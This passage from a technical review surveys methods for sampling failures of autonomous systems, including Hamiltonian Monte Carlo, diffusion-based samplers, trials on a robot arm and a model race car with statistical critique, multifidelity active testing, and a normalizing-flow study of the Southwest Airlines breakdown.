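Dawson and Fan took inspiration from two earlier sampling methods, neither of which uses gradients or repairs the system. In 2018 Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues tested autonomous vehicles with adaptive importance sampling. This technique draws more samples from regions where failures are common, then reweights them to estimate how often failures would occur under the original probabilities. RoCUS, which Yilun Zhou and colleagues published in 2021, uses MCMC to study how robot controllers behave.

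Reweighting would also work in principle with the 2023 failure distribution. Multiplying each sample's weight by e^(−J) cancels the exponential and recovers the prior, so the weighted share of failures estimates their true probability. But ten samples would give a very poor estimate.

In the same year as Dawson and Fan's paper, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, used gradients to sample failures with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This MCMC method gives the current point a random momentum and takes it through several gradient steps before accepting or rejecting the move, whereas MALA uses only one. Their target distribution is the prior times a narrow bell curve in the distance to failure. Like RADIUM's threshold, the curve penalizes runs that fall short of failure without favouring the most extreme failures.

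They tested a pendulum controller, a car approaching a pedestrian, and a lunar lander. Failures made up 98%, 78% and 16% of their samples, compared with 0.3%, 0.05% and 0.003% for plain random sampling. Even counting the time spent on gradients, the method found failures about seven, nine and two times as fast. In the car test, the two comparison methods found only failures caused by sensor noise, while this method also found ones in which the pedestrian changed course.

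The lander had several isolated failure modes, so Delecki and colleagues ran 30 separate chains and used a global optimizer to choose where each one started. This suggests that gradients help a sampler explore the area around a failure, but finding distant failures depends heavily on where the chains start. Dawson and Fan start five or ten chains from random draws.

### Diffusion models

Since 2024 several groups have trained diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce disturbances. The model learns to turn random noise into a realistic sample by removing the noise in small steps. It starts each sample from fresh noise, so it doesn't have to reach one failure by gradually changing another.

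*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called DiFS. It starts with random disturbances, simulates them, and keeps the 30% to 50% that come closest to failure. It trains the diffusion model on these, uses the model to generate new disturbances, and repeats the process with a stricter cutoff each time until the cutoff reaches the failure threshold. DiFS needs no gradients from the simulator.

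The largest test involved an F-16 ground-collision system with noise in six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps. This gave the problem 1,200 dimensions, compared with five in Dawson and Fan's F-16 problem. Delecki and colleagues first ran ten million random simulations to collect 1,000 true failures. They then measured coverage, the fraction of true failures that have a generated one nearby, and density, which is higher when generated failures fall where true ones are common.

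| Method on the F-16 | Density | Coverage | Samples that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 0.886 | 0.981 | 69% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.742 | 0.341 | 42% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 0.156 | 0.002 | 41% |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two bell curves, to the most dangerous samples. DiFS's 98% coverage on the F-16 is impressive for so many dimensions, but the researchers found no sign of separate modes in the disturbances. The lunar lander is a better test of whether DiFS finds separate modes, because it had two. DiFS covered 88% of the lander's true failures, even though a random run had less than a one in a million chance of failing.

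Later driving studies show that a diffusion model can also miss failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues trained one to cause collisions with a car that enters an intersection from one of four directions. Coverage was 90% for cars from the north, 80% for the south and 78% for the east, but only 43% for the west. The diffusion model still beat the cross-entropy method for every direction.

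*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) applies the same technique to planning a car's movements. It uses a separate model for each of the four directions other cars can come from, because a single model didn't work. Collisions with cars from the north were so much more common that they dominated the training data, and the model failed to capture collisions from the other directions.

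Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test so far, reported in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated another vehicle cutting in front of a truck driven by commercial software and added noise to the truck's estimate of its position. Random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, DiFS produced nine in 300, and adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300. The stress-testing collisions tended to follow a single pattern and needed much less likely noise than those from DiFS. Four of DiFS's nine collisions were physically unavoidable by the end, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner. Neither DiFS nor adaptive stress testing needed access to the planner's code. RMH could also run on such a system, but MALA would need a differentiable copy of it.

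*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Dawson and Fan's mathematics. Khandait and colleagues multiply a prior by e^(βS), where S is a score that should be higher for failures and β sets its strength. With S = J and β = 1, this is the 2023 failure distribution. They prove that, of all distributions with at least a given average score, one of this form is closest to the prior in Kullback-Leibler divergence. That is a good reason to use an exponential.

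Khandait and colleagues also prove that the reweighting makes failures more common if they tend to score higher than safe runs. If every failure scores at least 9.2 units above every safe run, half or more of the samples will be failures even when only one random run in 10,000 fails. This guarantee doesn't apply to Dawson and Fan's robot search problem, because the cost there can be low even when a hider escapes.

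DiffTilt's prior is a diffusion model trained in advance on disturbances and the behaviour they cause. A second model learns to predict the score and guides the sampling, so the simulator only checks selected candidates. On standard falsification benchmarks, DiffTilt matched or beat the leading methods.

The learned score makes DiffTilt resemble Bayesian optimization, whose name makes it easy to confuse with Dawson and Fan's approach. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the costs of the runs so far. It then simulates the most promising disturbance, one whose predicted cost is high or uncertain. This can save a lot of time when each simulation is slow, but the usual aim is to find the worst case rather than a representative set of failures. Dawson and Fan use no surrogate and run the simulator at every step.

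Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs a differentiable simulator, as MALA does, while DiFS and DiffTilt do not. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, DiFS and DiffTilt all lack a repair step. Adding one to DiFS could take a lot of computation, because DiFS used 100,000 simulations and 7.6 hours to learn the F-16 failures of one fixed controller, and every repair would change those failures. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between any of these samplers and Dawson and Fan's method. The 1,200-dimensional F-16 problem would suit such a comparison well, since the reference failures already exist. A study could give MALA, RMH and DiFS the same number of simulations on the same controller and compare their coverage. This would test Dawson and Fan's claim of diversity more directly than their own experiments did.

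## Trials on real robots and data from real failures

The comparisons above took place in simulation. Dawson and Fan also tried two of their designs on real robots in 2023, and the RADIUM paper added a trial on a model race car. Only the race car trial included failure rates.

### Two demonstrations

Dawson and Fan tested the search problem on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small robots that outside researchers can use remotely. They used three seekers and five hiders because larger teams were hard to test in the limited space. They first kept the seekers' paths fixed and optimized the hiders' paths, and the hiders easily escaped. They then optimized the seekers' paths, and the hiders could no longer escape. The planning took 41 seconds.

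The robots only followed planned paths, and the simulator already included the platform's speed limit. The trial mainly shows that real robots can track these paths closely enough for the simulated outcome to hold. A trial with robots that have to react to what they sense would be a harder test.

In the second trial, a Franka Research 3 robot arm pushed a bottle out of the way. A camera above the table estimated the bottle's height and radius, and the neural network used these to choose how high and how hard to push. It had no measurement of the bottle's mass, balance or friction. In a simple static model, a push slides an upright cylinder if the force exceeds μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient and mg the weight. It tips the cylinder if the force times the height of the push exceeds mgr, where r is the radius. The cylinder can therefore slide without tipping only if the push is lower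 than r/μ, so a low push is safer when the friction is unknown.

The initial policy knocked the bottle over, which Dawson and Fan attribute to the bottle's uncertain centre of mass. The repaired policy pushed it aside without tipping it. Dawson and Fan show one run of each policy and report no failure rates. The initial policy was unoptimized, so ordinary training in the same simulator might also have fixed the problem.

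Dawson and Fan offer this trial as evidence that a crude simulator can still help. They acknowledge that theirs would miss some failures, such as an uneven table catching the edge of the object. It would also raise false alarms, because friction can drop once an object starts to slide, which can prevent a fall the simulator predicts. A trial with one bottle is modest support for their point, but the repair did carry over to the real arm.

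### The race car

Dawson and colleagues tested RADIUM on a one-tenth-scale car in the highway task. The car's policy combined a controller that followed a planned path, a second controller that tried to avoid hitting the car in front, and a neural network that steered and accelerated using images from a depth camera. They first trained the network and the path by ordinary gradient descent. RADIUM then predicted a crash in simulation, and the real car crashed in the same situation. After the repair, the car did not crash in the worst case that RADIUM found for the new policy.

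They also ran both policies under disturbances drawn at random from the prior. The intervals below are exact 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate on the real car.

| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 hardware runs | Interval for the hardware rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44 (4.4%) | 5 (25%) | 9% to 49% |
| Repaired | 6 (0.6%) | 1 (5%) | 0.1% to 25% |

Dawson and colleagues describe the repaired policy as five times safer, but this rests on five failures in 20 runs with the original policy and one in 20 with the repaired one. If the repair made no difference on the real car and the six failures fell at random among the 40 runs, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test), well above the usual 5% cutoff. The paper leaves unclear whether both policies faced the same 20 disturbances. If they did,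 a paired test is more suitable. It gives 12.5% if the repaired car failed in a case where the original had also failed, and 22% if it didn't. If the true failure rates are 25% and 5%, about 60 runs per policy would give an 80% chance of a result below the 5% cutoff.

The repair probably helped. The drop from 44 to 6 in simulation is far too large to be chance, and the hardware result also showed an improvement. The size of the benefit on the real car remains uncertain.

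The trial gives much clearer evidence that the simulator understated risk for the original policy than for the repaired one. If the original policy's true failure rate were 4.4%, five or more failures in 20 runs would happen only about 0.15% of the time. If the repaired policy's true rate were 0.6%, at least one failure in 20 runs would happen about 11% of the time, so the trial doesn't rule out that rate, but the result is also compatible with a rate of 20%.

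Dawson and colleagues do not report what caused the five hardware failures. Repairing the policy in simulation was the right response if these were the predicted failures happening more often than expected, but more simulated repair might not prevent failures of a kind missing from the simulator.

Dawson and colleagues also suggest that the random noise in sampling keeps repairs from depending on quirks of the simulator. This is plausible because the noise makes sampling unlikely to settle on a policy that works only under a narrow set of simulated conditions. But they did not run the car with a policy repaired by adversarial gradient descent or Learning to Collide, so the trial cannot establish whether repairs found by sampling transfer better than repairs found by those methods.

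### The simulator and the prior

Dawson and colleagues concede that a search in simulation misses failures such as loose cables and dropped data packets. Searching on hardware instead would be expensive and could damage the robot. In 2023 Dawson and Fan argued that their method could catch some failures early in development and so reduce the cost of later hardware testing. This is reasonable as long as the hardware testing still happens. An engineer who skipped it for the race car would have expected the original policy to fail in about one run in 23, but it failed in one in four.

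Dawson and Fan also concede that the user must know the prior, and that any error in it carries over into the failure distribution. If an engineer sets a disturbance's probability 100 times too low, its weight relative to other disturbances is also 100 times too low. Under the 2023 formula, an extra 4.6 units of cost would offset this. But RADIUM gives little extra weight to severity beyond the failure threshold, so even a catastrophic failure could stay rare in the samples.

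Dawson and Fan suggest distributionally robust optimization as a remedy but leave it for future work. The engineer would specify a set of plausible priors, rather than a single one, and repair the design against the worst of them. Fan's group has since worked mostly on the gap between simulation and reality.

### Adding a few hardware runs

In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) used a small number of real runs to correct a simulator's predictions. They first simulated 900 evenly spaced conditions at several noise levels and recorded which ones led to failures. They then ran the real robot under conditions that the simulator predicted to be safe, favouring those that would take it through a wide range of positions or steering angles. To combine the simulated and real data, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates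 the risk at an untested point from results at nearby points. For each remaining run, they chose a condition that this model still predicted to be safe and that was as far as possible from earlier tests.

Dawson and his colleagues tried the method on a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target, with 20 hardware runs, and on a small race car that follows a curved path, with 30. They then checked the predictions against 20 new random runs on each robot.

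| Robot and actual outcome | Correct from simulation alone | Correct with hardware runs added |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, failure | 11% | 89% |
| Arm, success | 91% | 82% |
| Car, failure | 36% | 100% |
| Car, success | 100% | 100% |

The headline accuracies of 89% and 100% therefore cover only the runs that failed. The arm's percentages fit nine failures and 11 successes. On those counts, the hardware data raised correctly predicted failures from one to eight but also added one false alarm. Overall, correct predictions rose from 11 to 17 out of 20.

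The simulators had missed these failures because the arm's simulator did not model how far the arm could reach, and the car's did not model the sideways slip of the tyres. The real car therefore failed at lower speeds than predicted. Dawson's sampler would have missed these failures too if it had used the same simulators.

Both problems had only two uncertain numbers. For the arm, these were the block's starting coordinates, and for the car, they were the path's width and the target speed. Twenty or 30 runs can cover a two-dimensional space fairly well, but not the 20 dimensions of RADIUM's highway task. The comparison also favors the new method, because the simulation-only predictor had no hardware data. A comparison with randomly chosen hardware runs would have shown whether choosing the runs carefully mattered.

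The study took its simulated failures from a grid, so it did not test Dawson's sampler itself. It did use MCMC to choose the first hardware runs, sampling from a distribution much like RADIUM's but with the range of movement in place of the cost. It had no repair step.

*Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning* (Parashar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses tests that are expensive to run and failures that are hard to capture in a cost function. An expert, either a person or a language model according to Parashar's summary of the work, gives feedback on the failures found so far. The method uses this feedback to build a statistical model of failures, then uses the model to choose the next test, favoring new kinds of failure. On the block-pushing arm, the researchers traced one failure to gaps in the training data and another to the arm's joint limits.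 They also used one of the failures to repair the policy by supplying better demonstrations. This diagnosis is useful because better demonstrations can fill gaps in the training data but cannot change the joint limits.

Fan's group then worked with NVIDIA Research on a more general way to combine cheap and expensive tests. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the risk under a given set of conditions is estimated as

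average of (r − βs) + β × average of s

where r is the real system's risk, as predicted by a model trained on the real tests so far, and s is the risk measured in the cheap test. The first average covers a few similar conditions, and the second covers additional ones for which only s is needed. The correlation between r and s sets the weight β. If the cheap test has nothing to do with the real system, β is zero and the estimate ignores it.

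The method selects conditions with a high estimated risk but spreads them out to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly. Parashar and colleagues report that it found up to twice as many failures as other methods. The gain was smaller on a real four-legged robot, where they allowed 30 tests. About 60% of the method's tests found failures, compared with 50% for the main competitor, a difference within the variation between two repeats. But 20% of the method's tests found severe failures, while the competitor found none.

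Their other results show that the benefit of adding easier-to-run tests depends heavily on how well they correlate with the main tests. When they analysed a car's vision system, tests on synthetic images had a correlation of about 0.5 with tests on real ones. Using the synthetic images raised the share of tests that found failures from 14% to 24%. In a driving task that used replays of recorded drives as the easier-to-run tests, the correlation was only about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred, and the replays added little.

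Researchers at Waymo, the self-driving car company, developed the competing method in the four-legged robot trial. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues) describes the method, which searches for failures and estimates how often they occur, and demonstrates it on real driving data. Neither Waymo's method nor the work with NVIDIA uses Dawson's sampler, so they show commercial interest in the problem but not adoption of his solution. None of the physical trials above involves a power grid.

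### Learning from a failure that has already happened

*Rare Event Modeling with Self-Regularized Normalizing Flows* (Dawson, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that infers the hidden conditions behind a real failure from records of it, rather than simulating possible failures. Because the method uses observed data, its result approximates an ordinary Bayesian posterior.

Failures leave few records. A flexible model trained on four days of failure data will fit their accidental details, while one that stays close to thousands of normal records may miss what went wrong. The new method, CALNF, uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes simple random noise into samples from a complicated distribution. CALNF draws several random subsets of the failure data and trains a single network on all of them and on the normal data, with a different label for each. A penalty keeps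 the distributions for the failure subsets close to one another. CALNF then searches for the label whose distribution best fits all the failure data. Since every label uses the same network, the normal data help shape the model of the failure.

Dawson and colleagues compared CALNF with three other approaches on four problems. It fit unseen failure data best on three of them and came slightly behind an ensemble of separate networks on the fourth, a two-dimensional toy problem. In one test, they trained it on ten normal drone flights and a single flight with a fault, and it predicted another faulty flight better than the other approaches did. When they removed parts of the method, they found that most of the benefit came from the random subsets and that the final search for a label made little difference.

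Their main case study is the breakdown at Southwest Airlines in December 2022, when the airline cancelled more than 16,000 flights and disrupted travel for over two million passengers. They built a model of the airline's ten busiest airports, in which planes queue for runways and a flight can leave only if a plane is available. They then used CALNF to infer hidden quantities, such as runway delays and the number of planes at each airport every morning, from public departure and arrival times.

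Three of the four busiest airports, Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas, had severe cold and longer runway delays, while Las Vegas had neither. The distribution of planes looked normal on the first day, but over the next three days Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix became increasingly short of planes. Nearly half the planes bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix normally passed through Denver or Midway first, which suggests how bad weather in one place could ground flights in another. Dawson and colleagues propose that airlines watch the number of spare planes at such airports as an early warning.

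The locations of the planes are not public, so the researchers could not check this result directly. Their model also has no variable for crews, although the pilots' union blamed poor crew management. Some of the apparent shortage of planes could be a shortage of pilots in the right places. Like the 2023 method, CALNF can find only causes that someone has included in the model.

Dawson and colleagues suggest using the inferred conditions to stress-test new schedules. The same idea could give the 2023 method a more realistic prior, in which problems at several airports or on several power lines tend to occur together. But CALNF does not estimate how likely a breakdown is, so the engineer would still have to supply that probability.
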